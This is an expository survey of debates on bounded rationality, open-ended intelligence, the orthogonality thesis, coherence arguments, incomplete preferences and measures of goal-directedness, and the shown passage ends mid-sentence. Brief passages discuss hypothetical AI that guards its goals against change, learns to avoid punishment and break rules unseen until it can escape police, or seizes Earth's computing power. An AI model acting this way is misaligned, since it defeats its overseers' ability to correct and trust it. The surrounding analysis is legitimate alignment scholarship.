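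Thorstad replies in *Why Bounded Rationality (in Epistemology)?* that theories of bounded rationality can avoid these charges if they follow the tradition in cognitive science. That tradition treats limits as facts about an agent and its surroundings that researchers can study, rather than as a matter of how people use the word "rational". Bounded norms then apply mainly to how an agent conducts inquiry, including how long it thinks and which method it uses. This fits Thorstad's view that one should assess an act separately from the thinking behind it.

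The person in the earlier example who imagines a single outcome will sometimes choose the option with a 30% chance. That choice is wrong by an ideal standard, because the evidence favours the other option. Stopping after one sample is still right by a bounded standard, because two more would lower hourly earnings from $192 to $164. Both judgements can be true, but the person could act on the ideal one only by already knowing which option the evidence favours.

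## Intelligence without fixed goals, 2012 to 2026

Russell and Subramanian's optimal programs, AIXI and the resource-rational mind all start from a utility function or a reward that someone has supplied. Some critics think this is a bigger mistake than ignoring a mind's limits, because real minds form their goals as they go along and sometimes abandon them.

### A machine that makes Mickey Mouses

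In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel and Muehlhauser discussed a machine far more intelligent than people whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, which allowed for such a machine. He still found its goal stupid and wanted an account of intelligence that would explain why. Muehlhauser answered that the goal is stupid only by the standards of someone with other goals.

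Muehlhauser also doubted that the machine would ever change its goal, and cited a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The argument is that an agent can judge a new goal only by its present one. Suppose the machine expects to make a trillion Mickey Mouses if it keeps its goal, and only a thousand if it switches to curing diseases. Cures have no value under its present goal, however many there are, so it keeps that goal.

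Goertzel replied that a machine's goal might change without the machine deciding to change it. If using explicit goals to control everything a real system does takes too much computation, its other processes could shift it from some goals to others. Omohundro's argument covers only changes that the agent evaluates, so it doesn't rule this out, but it does give the agent a reason to guard against such drift. A machine with a 1% chance of losing its goal each year has only a 37% chance of still having it after a century, so it should be willing to devote a lot of resources to safeguards. Neither man had evidence on the engineering question of whether safeguards would work without taking too many resources. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument, and pointed out that the other side had none either.

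He did suggest that a goal might be "stupid" if a highly intelligent system, free to interact with the world and revise its highest goals in the light of experience, would be very unlikely to end up with it. But by this definition nearly every specific goal would count as stupid, including curing malaria by 2040. A fairer test would start some systems with the Mickey Mouse goal and others with the malaria goal, and compare how often they drop each goal. Even then, a machine of the kind Muehlhauser described would keep the goal it started with, although it was free to change it.

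### Possible minds and likely minds

The argument continued that April in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), which turned to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Goertzel didn't care what was possible in principle, and instead proposed an "interdependency thesis", according to which levels of intelligence and final goals are highly correlated in practice.

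Bostrom's thesis and Goertzel's can both be true, just as any waist size can go with any leg length even though some combinations are rare. Bostrom's thesis rules out the inference that a machine must have sensible goals because it is very intelligent, but it doesn't specify which goals machines are likely to have. Goertzel's thesis is about likelihood, but it doesn't specify which goals go with high intelligence, so it gives no particular reason to expect good ones.

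In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) adds that people will build AI systems, teach them and work with them, rather than pick them at random from all possible minds. This is a good reason not to worry about what share of possible minds would be dangerous, but it isn't evidence about how the teaching will turn out.

Bostrom also claimed that, in practice, it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that values only calculating the digits of π than one that values human welfare. Goertzel saw no evidence for this. He thought that so simple a task might not need a superintelligence, and that the goal would probably be subverted in the real world. A reader of the dialogue objected that people already spend their careers on π, and that building supercomputers to calculate it draws on many sciences. So a simple goal can occupy a capable mind,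 though these people presumably have other goals too.

In the 2015 review, Goertzel also argued that preserving a goal could be a handicap. If powerful AI systems compete, one that is free to create any successor should beat one that only creates successors with its own goals. The freer system has more designs to choose from, so its best design can't be less powerful. But how much this freedom helps depends on the orthogonality thesis. If every ability can be combined with every goal without added difficulty, requiring a particular goal rules out no abilities, and the freer system gains nothing. Goertzel's argument therefore also depends on the interdependency thesis. He doubted that such a contest was likely.

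### Where agents and goals come from

David Weinbaum (Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels developed a fuller alternative. Their paper *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) starts with Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They raise three objections to the definition's assumptions.

One problem is that the definition assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment. The processes that create this boundary, such as evolution, might be intelligent too, but the definition excludes them. Researchers studying embedded agents had a similar worry. Orseau and Ring had already proposed a measure in which the environment computes the agent, but it still has a fixed utility function.

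Weinbaum and Veitas also object to goals given in advance. Setting a goal defines a problem, and they think general intelligence starts earlier, with working out what the problems are. Giving an agent every possible goal at once wouldn't help, because whatever serves some goals harms others. An agent that wanted equally to light a room and to keep it dark would have no reason to touch the switch.

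Their other complaint is that the definition leaves out environments with other intelligent agents, whose goals may take shape only as the agents interact. This is too strong, because an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense can respond to everything the agent has done, so it could be a program that simulates another learner with changing preferences. Such an environment can't contain an agent as powerful as AIXI, but the later work on reflective oracles dealt with that. The complaint does hold for the agent's own goal, to get as much reward as possible, which never changes through its dealings with others.

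Weinbaum and Veitas replace ready-made agents with individuation, an idea from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Individuation is the process by which something becomes a distinct thing, and it never quite finishes. Their example is two people arguing about something they have to do together. Each wants to persuade the other, and this tension drives the argument. Whatever they agree on becomes a shared position, and the pair starts to act as a unit. Any remaining disagreements may later change the unit or break it up. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that nobody could deduce the outcome beforehand, because each person changes in response to the other.

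They think values form in a similar way. In a large market, buyers and sellers may at first agree on very different prices for the same good. As news of these deals spreads, prices converge, and a stable price can then guide what people do. The example explains how a price forms, but it explains less well how values begin, because buyers already want to pay less and sellers already want to get more.

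Weinbaum and Veitas define open-ended intelligence as a process in which a population of different, interacting parts "achieves progressively higher levels of coordination". The parts resolve some of their incompatibilities locally and so form larger individuals, which can interact in turn. Examples are evolution, growing brains, beehives and slime moulds. By this definition, evolution is intelligent, as well as the animals it produces. Weinbaum and Veitas present this as a complement to the usual definition, which they think works for problems that are already well defined. But they also attribute limited intelligence to rivers, galaxies and wars, so it is unclear what the concept excludes.

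They sketch a way to measure it. Let H be entropy, the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to learn something's state. The integration of a population P with parts p₁, p₂ and so on is

$$I(P) = \sum_i H(p_i) - H(P)$$

This quantity is zero if the parts are independent, and rises as their states come to depend on each other. A second quantity, operational complexity, is meant to measure how many different things the population can do. To calculate it, one splits the population into two groups in every possible way and finds how many bits each group's state reveals about the other's. One then averages the results for each size of the smaller group and adds up the averages. Intelligence is supposed to be some function of the two quantities, but Weinbaum and Veitas don't specify which.

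They write that independent parts have the highest operational complexity, but their formula gives such parts the lowest. Suppose four switches are each on half the time. If the switches are independent, no group reveals anything about another, so the operational complexity is zero. If all four always match, it is 2 bits. If they form two independent pairs, and the switches within each pair always match, it is about 2.33 bits. In this case the formula gives partial coordination the highest value, as the theory requires.

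The theory predicts very little. Weinbaum and Veitas call open-ended intelligence "inherently unpredictable as to its final products", and aren't sure that anyone can quantify individuation in general. The theory does broadly imply that clusters will form where parts interact more often with those they are compatible with. In Weinbaum and Veitas's example, people in a crowd who speak different languages soon talk mostly to those who share their own. But this would happen even if everyone had the same fixed goal of finding someone to talk to, so it doesn't count against the goal-directed model.

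### Career changes, epicycles and children

Goertzel took up open-ended intelligence in his 2015 review and gave more concrete arguments for it. He begins with the goals of real people, which are ideas they hold in mind or that others set for them. These goals change constantly and have only limited influence on what people do.

A defender of the goal-directed model can reply that only subgoals change, while the values behind them stay the same. Someone who gives up law for nursing may have wanted useful work all along and found that law didn't provide it. This is probably often true, but it is too easy to find a constant value after the fact. If the same person had given up nursing for law, one could say that they had always wanted independence. The reply explains something only if one names the values beforehand and uses them to predict which changes the person will make.

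Goertzel next argues that it may be mathematically possible to fit a utility function to anything a finite system does (the proof belongs to a later debate), but that doing so resembles adding epicycles. Ptolemy's astronomy used epicycles, circles that travel on other circles, to explain how the planets move, and enough of them can fit almost any path. The comparison is fair when someone constructs the utility function after seeing the behaviour. Such a function is like the complicated formula that fits 2, 4, 6, 8 and then continues with 58.

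It is less fair to a simple function stated in advance. The payment scheme in the late-bus experiment gave people such a function, and it correctly predicted when they would take more care. People often come near to an ideal reasoner in perception and movement, so Goertzel's claim that they don't come even close to the rational agent model is too sweeping. It is more plausible for art and romance, which he also mentions.

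His last argument is that a developing child becomes "interested in fundamentally different things", as well as learning new facts and skills and getting better at achieving existing goals. Some genes act only once a child has reached a certain stage, and by then the child faces new problems from other people and the physical world. A machine that had to keep maximising its original goals could not develop in this way. Goertzel objects that Yudkowsky's ideal AI could not discover that its first goals came from a poor understanding of the world.

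The best answer is that an agent can be uncertain about its own values. In the second part of the dialogue, Muehlhauser made the related point that people are still confused about what they want. Suppose a child is 80% sure that football suits them better than the piano, and an enjoyable piano lesson is three times as likely if the piano suits them better. After one enjoyable lesson, the probability that the piano suits them better rises from 20% to 43%, and after two it is 69%. The child's main interest changes from football to the piano, while their aim is still to do whatever suits them best. An AI could revise its first goals in the same way.

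This explanation works when the child already sees the piano as a possibility and can recognise evidence in its favour. Puberty is harder to explain this way. A ten-year-old who finds romance boring isn't mistaken about what they enjoy, and when they feel differently at fifteen, they have changed rather than learned. Even if the genes contained the timetable all along, the fixed thing is a programme of development, not a goal that the child pursues.

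Goertzel still sees a role for goals. His AI system OpenCog has explicit goals and is designed to be far more goal-driven than any person. He expects these goals to guide the system without fully controlling it, and thinks they may be a way to start a more open-ended intelligence. He also says that the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments is still "a useful working definition" for building AI. He doubts that this definition will seem relevant to AI systems a thousand years from now, but nobody can test that today. He and Muehlhauser therefore disagree less than it seems about how to build a system now.

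### Two goals at the top

A later essay by Goertzel, *Open-Ended Motivations*, gives open-ended intelligences two core goals, individuation (surviving as a distinct individual) and self-transcendence (growing into something one's present self couldn't understand). Other goals tend to be subgoals of these. This view is surprisingly close to the reply that people's subgoals change while their values stay the same.

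The two core goals, individuation and self-transcendence, conflict because a system that stays as it is doesn't grow, and one that changes radically may not survive as the same individual. Goertzel therefore suggests reasoning about them in a paraconsistent logic, which allows some contradictions without making every statement provable. The conflict makes the theory hard to test, since staying the same counts as individuation and changing counts as self-transcendence. Goertzel adds that one can often identify a system's goals in hindsight but generally can't predict what they will be after a transformation.

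Goertzel also returns to the Mickey Mouse machine in its better-known form, a superintelligence that turns the universe into paperclips. An open-ended intelligence would not do this, because it would destroy itself in the process. He doesn't claim that a paperclip maximiser is impossible, but he would class it as a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence, though this would not make it any less dangerous.

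One claim in the essay is testable in principle. Goertzel expects minds that reason quickly but have little memory to develop in jumps, because they forget the steps that led from their old ideas to their new ones. Minds with more memory should change more smoothly. A researcher could vary a learning program's memory and look for jumps, but would first need a way to measure how far apart two states of the program are. Goertzel suggests counting the operations needed to turn one state into the other.

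### Learning what to do from examples

Akira Pyinya's proposal, *Beyond Rewards and Values*, keeps AIXI's prediction method but removes its reward signal. The agent has a record of what someone observed and did in situations where they acted rightly. It uses Solomonoff induction to weight the policies that fit this record, then chooses its action at random, in proportion to the weights. Like AIXI, it is an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly, but nobody has to give it a goal.

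Pyinya's example is a robot that makes paperclips. At first a person controls it, and has it buy materials or extract them legally, look after itself and obey the law. From the record of these actions, the robot learns to do all these things together, without treating obeying the law as a means to more paperclips. Then it works alone, and people later judge its actions and add the right ones to the record.

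Pyinya warns that the agent might learn to avoid punishment instead of obeying the law, and that nobody would notice until it was clever enough to escape the police. Suppose the shortest program for obeying the law has 100 bits, the shortest for avoiding punishment has 102, and both fit every example. Their weights are then 80% and 20%. If the agent has ten chances to break the law unseen, and each time chooses between the programs at random according to their weights, it has an 89% chance of breaking the law at least once. Always following the most likely policy would prevent this here, but would be disastrous if the program for avoiding punishment were the shorter one.

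It is also unclear why such an agent would surpass the people it learns from. Pyinya expects it to make paperclips much more efficiently than they do, because it can consider more policies and predict faster. But an agent that perfectly predicts what a human operator would do next also predicts the operator's mistakes. And since the possible policies include maximising some value, the agent may well conclude that the examples came from someone pursuing a goal, and do the same. So the proposal shows that a designer may not need to specify a goal, but not that intelligent agents have none. Researchers can test computable versions by training one agent on examples and another on rewards, then comparing them in situations new to both.

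### Doing mathematics mathematically

*After Orthogonality* (Grietzer, 2026) goes further, arguing that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. In Grietzer's view, people instead follow practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice includes certain kinds of action, the standards for judging them, and the habits and resources they require. Grietzer's formula is "promote x x-ingly". For example, a mathematician wants mathematics to flourish, and tries to bring this about by doing good mathematics.

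The mathematician Terence Tao has written that the best mathematics builds on earlier work and leads to more good work of many kinds. Grietzer takes this to mean that one can't neatly divide mathematics into things that are valuable in themselves and things that are only useful. It also suggests that, among the actions that belong to any such practice, the best by the practice's own standards must usually also be roughly the best for its future. There are exceptions. If a billionaire promised $100 billion for research provided that the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, doing it would greatly benefit mathematics even though the long division itself would be poor mathematics.

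Grietzer also gives a rule for practising a virtue such as kindness. An action gets points for how kind it is, up to a limit, and for how much future kindness it leads to, up to a lower limit. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3. Helping a neighbour might score 8 + 1 = 9. Showing the neighbour's children how to help might be slightly less kind in itself but lead to more kindness later, and score 7 + 2.8 = 9.8, so the agent does that. Terrorising a town into being kind might score 1 for the action and at most 3 for its results, however much kindness follows, so its total can't exceed 4.

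This rule maximises a sum, and that sum is a utility function. Grietzer concedes in a note that one can describe such agents as maximising expected utility, although the function looks unnatural because it depends on the agent's own actions as well as their outcomes. The claim that rational people don't have goals therefore means only that they don't aim at a final state of the world whose value is separate from how they reach it.

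Grietzer argues that aiming at such states can go badly wrong. Scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would use propaganda and fraud whenever these seemed likely to help. Science works better when scientists have to persuade each other with research, because this filters out many of their mistakes. One can object that a clever goal-pursuer would see this and adopt a rule against fraud. Grietzer replies that the total amount of excellence in a practice often has no clear meaning from outside that practice. If Aristotle's philosophy is among the best ever written, someone who wants as much excellent philosophy as possible has to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece. People who simply try to do good philosophy don't face that question. This reply is fairly convincing for philosophy but less so for medicine, where the number of people cured is a clear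 quantity.

Where a practice ends matters greatly for AI. An AI mathematician is presumably still doing mathematics when it opens a programming tool, but not when it takes over the Earth for its computing power. Grietzer thinks practices have natural boundaries, but admits that it is hard to say exactly where they lie. Grietzer relies on general virtues such as kindness and honesty to govern what an agent does outside a practice.

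A reader commenting at The Gradient, which published the essay, questions whether any of this comes naturally to machines. If a machine's nature is to optimise, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which gives no guidance. But part of the dispute is whether trained machines are optimisers by nature.

An experiment would be more informative, and Grietzer comes closest of these writers to describing one. An appendix lists conditions under which training by reward could produce an agent that promotes a value such as honesty by honest means. Honesty learned in some situations must carry over to others. The agent must be able to become more capable without becoming less honest, as a considerate manager can become more effective without becoming ruthless. Honest actions must also usually bring in enough resources to make up for the opportunities to gain power that the agent passes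 up. Grietzer compares this to an actor who gets to work with great directors by acting well in regional theatre, without first having to become President to get their attention.

Any of these conditions could be false. Grietzer also claims that such agents keep their values better during training than agents that aim at outcomes. To test this, researchers could reward one group of agents mainly for acting honestly and another for the total honesty that results from their actions, then put both under the same pressure to become more capable.

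## What coherence arguments prove and how goal-directedness is defined, 2017 to 2025

Grietzer conceded that one can describe a virtuous agent as maximising expected utility if its utility function may depend on its own actions. The same is true of every agent, which is a problem for a popular argument that highly capable minds must look like utility maximisers, whatever their designers intend. The best-known version of the argument is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

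### Paying to go in circles

Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. Starting with a slice of mushroom, they pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, another to swap that for onion, and a third to get back to mushroom. They have the slice they started with and three cents less, and they would make the same trades again until their money ran out. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign onion a higher number than itself.

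The person has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, keeping the first slice) does better in one respect they care about and no worse in any other. Yudkowsky argues that any agent whose choices don't fit expected utility will follow a dominated strategy somewhere. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very powerful AI may waste resources in ways that are hard to spot. If people can't spot the waste, the AI will look coherent to them, so they should expect it to look like a utility maximiser.

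In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem showing that an agent's preferences among gambles fit some utility function if and only if they meet four axioms. Completeness means that, given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Independence means that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and any third option C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. Continuity means that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it ranks a gamble between A and C above B when the chance of A is high enough, and below B when that chance is low enough.

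The pizza preferences break transitivity. To show what goes wrong without independence, Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with both chances of winning halved. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires $1 million to have more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million, and the second requires it to have less.

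To exploit this, someone sets a switch to "$1 million for certain" and announces a coin toss that pays nothing on heads and whatever the switch is set to on tails. Before the toss, the player has a 50% chance of $1 million and pays a penny to move the switch to "90% chance of $5 million". If the coin lands tails, the player pays another penny to move it back.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends money pumps for the first three axioms but finds only something close to one for continuity. Yudkowsky says the pizza and switch examples are reasons to expect that a proof exists, not proofs themselves.

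### A utility function for every behaviour

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that being a utility maximiser, in this sense, rules out no behaviour at all. Let π be any policy, meaning a rule that fixes an action after every possible history. Define the utility of a whole history of actions a and observations o as

$$U_\pi(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_n o_n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_{t-1} o_{t-1}) \text{ for every } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

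An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever it observes, and no agent can get more than 1, so π maximises expected utility.

The condition has to cover the whole history. Shah's own version gave a point for each action that matched the policy, which works if the agent runs forever. But if the policy is to switch off at the tenth step, an agent that disobeys once by staying on, then obeys for another ninety steps, gets more points than one that always obeys.

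One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. It maximises a utility function of this kind, but nobody would say that it has a goal, and it is hard to see what exploiting it would mean. The pizza eater may also be maximising such a function, since they may enjoy going round in circles. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares this to a traveller who pays an airline, ends up back at home and doesn't feel exploited, because they wanted to make the trip.

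The argument rules out some behaviour only if it restricts what utility can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* restricts it to the state of the world at a fixed final time. Suppose a robot can end up in either the kitchen or the study. It goes to the kitchen when it starts in the hall, and to the study when it starts in the garden. A utility function over whole histories can fit this behaviour, but a function over final rooms can fit it only if it gives both rooms the same value. A function that gives every final state the same value fits any behaviour, so the argument has to exclude such functions too.

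This restriction also lets us predict something about an agent without knowing its goal. Suppose a robot turns left or right and then presses one of three buttons. On the left, every button leads to the same room, while on the right each leads to a different one. If the robot cares only about which room it ends up in, and the values of the four rooms are random numbers, the best room is on the right three times out of four. If it cares about whole histories, each side offers three, so it is equally likely to go left or right. The AI researcher Alex Turner has proved more general results of this kind. Agents that care about states tend to keep their options open, but agents with arbitrary preferences over histories don't. Real goals aren't random, so the three-in-four figure is only a rough guide to what designers would get.

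Yudkowsky's examples assume such restrictions. In one, a hospital administrator cares only about how many lives the budget saves. If the administrator buys a $1 million liver transplant that saves one life and refuses a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, moving the money would save more lives. Without the assumption about lives, we couldn't call this a mistake, because the administrator might value buying livers. Coherence constrains how an agent with a certain kind of goal would act, but it doesn't determine the goal.

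Shah's critics mostly accept the proof. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Training may provide that connection, because people usually train AI systems by grading results, and a system that went in circles would get poor grades. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, AI Impacts similarly describes a pressure towards coherence, which acts only on creatures with preferences that their own choices could thwart. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about how minds develop, which the theorems don't establish. Researchers have since begun to test it on language models.

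### Preferences with gaps

Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, explains that the argument has three steps: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and people can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do. Bales rejects all three. Shah's proof is a problem for the third step, and the weak point of the second is the axiom of completeness.

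In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, reviewed the theorems people cite for the second step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The theorems about sure losses from inconsistent betting odds are, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considered the real argument, assumes complete and transitive preferences. None of them proves that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

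Completeness is a substantive requirement, even though an agent offered two things has to do something, because it rules out one of the two ways to have no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take either pot if it gains an extra dollar. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the egg, the album, and the egg with the dollar would all need the same utility, yet the person prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

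Suppose this person has the egg and the dollar. They swap both for the album, since they have no preference between the two options. Then, for the same reason, they swap the album for the egg alone, and they have lost a dollar. Thornley answers that they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They can still take the album, but they then keep it instead of swapping it for the egg.

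Thornley also proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades. Suppose the policy left only option C, although the agent would rather have D. The policy excludes D because D is worse than something the agent turned down, say A. C is worse than D, so it is also worse than A. Everything ahead was therefore worse than A, and an agent that foresaw the trades would have taken A.

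Gustafsson's case for completeness relies on the principle that options no longer available don't affect whether a choice is rational. The person holding the album is choosing between the album and an egg, and the dollar is gone either way. The principle is reasonable for a theory of rationality, though it is probably more convincing when applied to sunk costs than to promises people make to themselves. Thornley argues that it doesn't help predict how AI will behave. That would require showing that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down, and they have an obvious reason not to.

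*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gave a different argument for completeness. Wentworth had written in 2019 that agents with incomplete preferences needn't waste anything, but he had since changed his mind. The new argument treats such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. For example, suppose the members are John and David, who share pizzas. From best to worst, John ranks the toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. Each gets 3 points for his favourite, 2 for the next and 1 for the last.

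Suppose on 50 of 100 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 50 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. The table gives their total points for this arrangement and the alternatives.

| Plan for the 100 evenings | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Accept neither swap | 200 | 150 |
| Accept both swaps | 250 | 200 |
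| Accept only mushroom for anchovy | 300 | 100 |
| Accept only anchovy for pepperoni | 150 | 250 |

Both do better if each gives up his veto. If they sign a contract to do so, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which removes the gaps. When one kind of offer is much more common than the other, a contract that applies only with a certain probability can still make both better off. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps have a reason to turn themselves into utility maximisers. They admit that their argument is weakened because John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract.

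Thornley replied that the argument fails whichever way one removes this inconsistency. An agent that looks ahead can accept trades that it sees will lead to something better, without changing its preferences. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't notice what it is missing, so it has no reason to change them either. A designer who looks ahead might still choose complete preferences for an agent that can't, but that is the designer's decision, not the agent's. Thornley would instead leave gaps in an agent's preferences, and hopes to use them to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

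*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turned the reply into theorems. Petersen's agent compares whole plans and rules out any that is worse than another available plan. Among the rest, it avoids plans worse than ones it could have followed earlier, and otherwise picks freely. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it doesn't know what will happen. In the pizza example, the agent would rule out refusing both swaps, because both members prefer accepting both. It could follow any of the other three plans, because it has no preference among them.

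Petersen considers whether such an agent's past choices gradually remove its freedom until it behaves just like a utility maximiser. In Petersen's example, a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay when it set off. When options appear that the agent had never considered, its past choices can settle some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves a permanent limit on how many.

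So an agent can avoid waste without having complete preferences. A defender of utility maximisation can still say that for every capable agent with incomplete preferences there is an equally capable one with complete preferences, and that the second is often simpler to describe or build. That may be true, but it is a guess about which designs are likely, and a defender who relies on it gives up the claim that capable agents *must* look like utility maximisers.

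### Momentum or fitness

People who find coherence arguments convincing often expect there to be a simple theory of rational minds that includes expected utility. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this expectation, and doubted it, in the essay *Realism about rationality* (2018). The theory in question has to be a simple and powerful account of how intelligence works, so AIXI doesn't count, just as fundamental physics doesn't count as a simple theory of biology. The essay's central question is whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like the fitness of an organism.

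Ngo thinks intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum, with a short definition that leaves nearly everything about it still to be explained. Momentum is mass times velocity, and this formula applies to any object. If a 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a 1-kilogram ball at rest and they stick together, they move off at 2 metres per second, whatever they are made of. Fitness is roughly an organism's expected number of surviving offspring, but working out the fitness of a particular moth requires knowing about the bark it rests on, the eyesight of local birds and many other things.

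Shah agreed with much of this and added that the answer matters because a theory as precise as physics lets people build one idea on top of another and trust the result. With a looser theory, errors add up after a step or two, so a long chain of reasoning from expected utility to the behaviour of a future machine would be unreliable even if each step looked sound.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy disagreed with Ngo, arguing that a field is messy when its subject takes a lot of information to specify. A theory of intelligence in general should be simpler than a description of the human brain, just as a theory of planets in general should be simpler than a description of the Earth. Psychology is messy because it is about one complicated species, so it is poor evidence that a general theory of intelligence will be messy. This argument is a good reason to expect that a simple theory exists, but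 the theory might explain very little about any particular mind.

Fitness is a more encouraging comparison than Ngo suggests, because biologists have general results about it. Suppose the parents of the next 100 offspring are 20 males and 80 females. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 5 offspring each and the females 1.25. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and the sexes should move towards equal numbers. The biologist Ronald Fisher made this argument famous. It assumes that sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, but it needs no information about bark or birds. A theory like this can explain why unrelated creatures have something in common, but nobody could use it to design a moth. If the theory of rational minds is similar, it could support a modest description claim but would offer little guidance for building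 a mind.

### How much of a goal a thermostat has

If every behaviour maximises some utility function, a useful definition of goal-directedness needs another way to separate a chess program from a twitching robot. Most attempts start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Dennett says we can predict what a thing will do by using the laws of physics, by assuming it will work as designed, or by treating it as a rational agent. The third method, which he calls the intentional stance, is to work out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants according to those beliefs. For Dennett, something has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

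On the intentional stance, a thermostat set to 20 degrees "wants" the room at 20 and "believes" that it is at 18, so it will turn on the heating. The rule "the switch closes below 20 degrees" is just as short and gives the same correct prediction. The intentional stance is far more useful for a chess program. A player who leaves a queen undefended can expect the program to take it, even without having read the code. Dennett saw no sharp boundary between the two cases.

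Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. A device is a direct rule from observations to actions, and an agent is a goal together with a standard method of pursuing it. One predicts the behaviour using a weighted mixture of devices, then again using a weighted mixture of agents, and compares the results with Bayes's formula. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

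$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{\sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(\text{behaviour})}{\sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(\text{behaviour}) + \sum_f w_f\, f(\text{behaviour})}$$

where π_u(behaviour) is the probability that an agent with goal u would have acted as observed, f(behaviour) is the same for device f, and the weights w favour simple goals and simple devices. They tried this on the paths of an object moving around a small grid.

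The results depend on the lengths of the descriptions, which are invented here for illustration. Suppose the thermostat's switching rule takes 10 bits and the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees takes 12. Both predict its behaviour perfectly, so the probability that it is an agent is 20%, and more observations of the same kind will never change that. For the chess program, suppose the goal of winning takes 20 bits more than the best simple rule, such as capturing whenever possible, but each move the program makes has a probability of 1 in 5 under the goal and only 1 in 10 under the rule. After 40 moves, the odds are about a million to one that the program is an agent.

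These odds eventually reverse if the devices include every possible program, because the chess program's own code is a device that predicts every move with certainty. If that code is a million bits long, it becomes a more probable explanation than the goal after about 430,000 moves. An observer should therefore call the program an agent after watching one game, but a device after watching ten thousand, if they can search through programs of that length. So the measure depends on how much the observer has seen and can compute, as well as on the program, which fits Dennett's view that a stance is a tool for making predictions.

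*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently, and proposes an intervention test for finding one. Researchers list the relevant variables (say, the switch and the room temperature) and the mechanism behind each, meaning how it depends on the others. They then change one mechanism at a time and check whether any other mechanism changes in response. If the rule behind the switch changes when the mechanism behind the temperature does, the switch may be a decision and the temperature its goal. To check that the temperature isn't just a means to something else, they cut off its effects on everything else and see whether the rule behind the switch still changes.

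Suppose an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still closes the switch below 20 degrees, which makes a cold room colder, so it fails the test. But if the system includes the engineers who design thermostats, it passes, because they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. The chess program's result depends on its design. If the rules changed so that a player who is checkmated wins, a program that searches ahead using the rules it is given would start to choose moves that lead to its own checkmate. A program that has memorised its moves would play as before unless someone retrained it. This test comes closest to the stronger reading of the goal-directed model, in which a goal inside the agent causes the behaviour, but the result depends on where one draws the boundary around the system.

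MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, defined a score rather than a yes-or-no test. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function U than by assuming that it acts at random:

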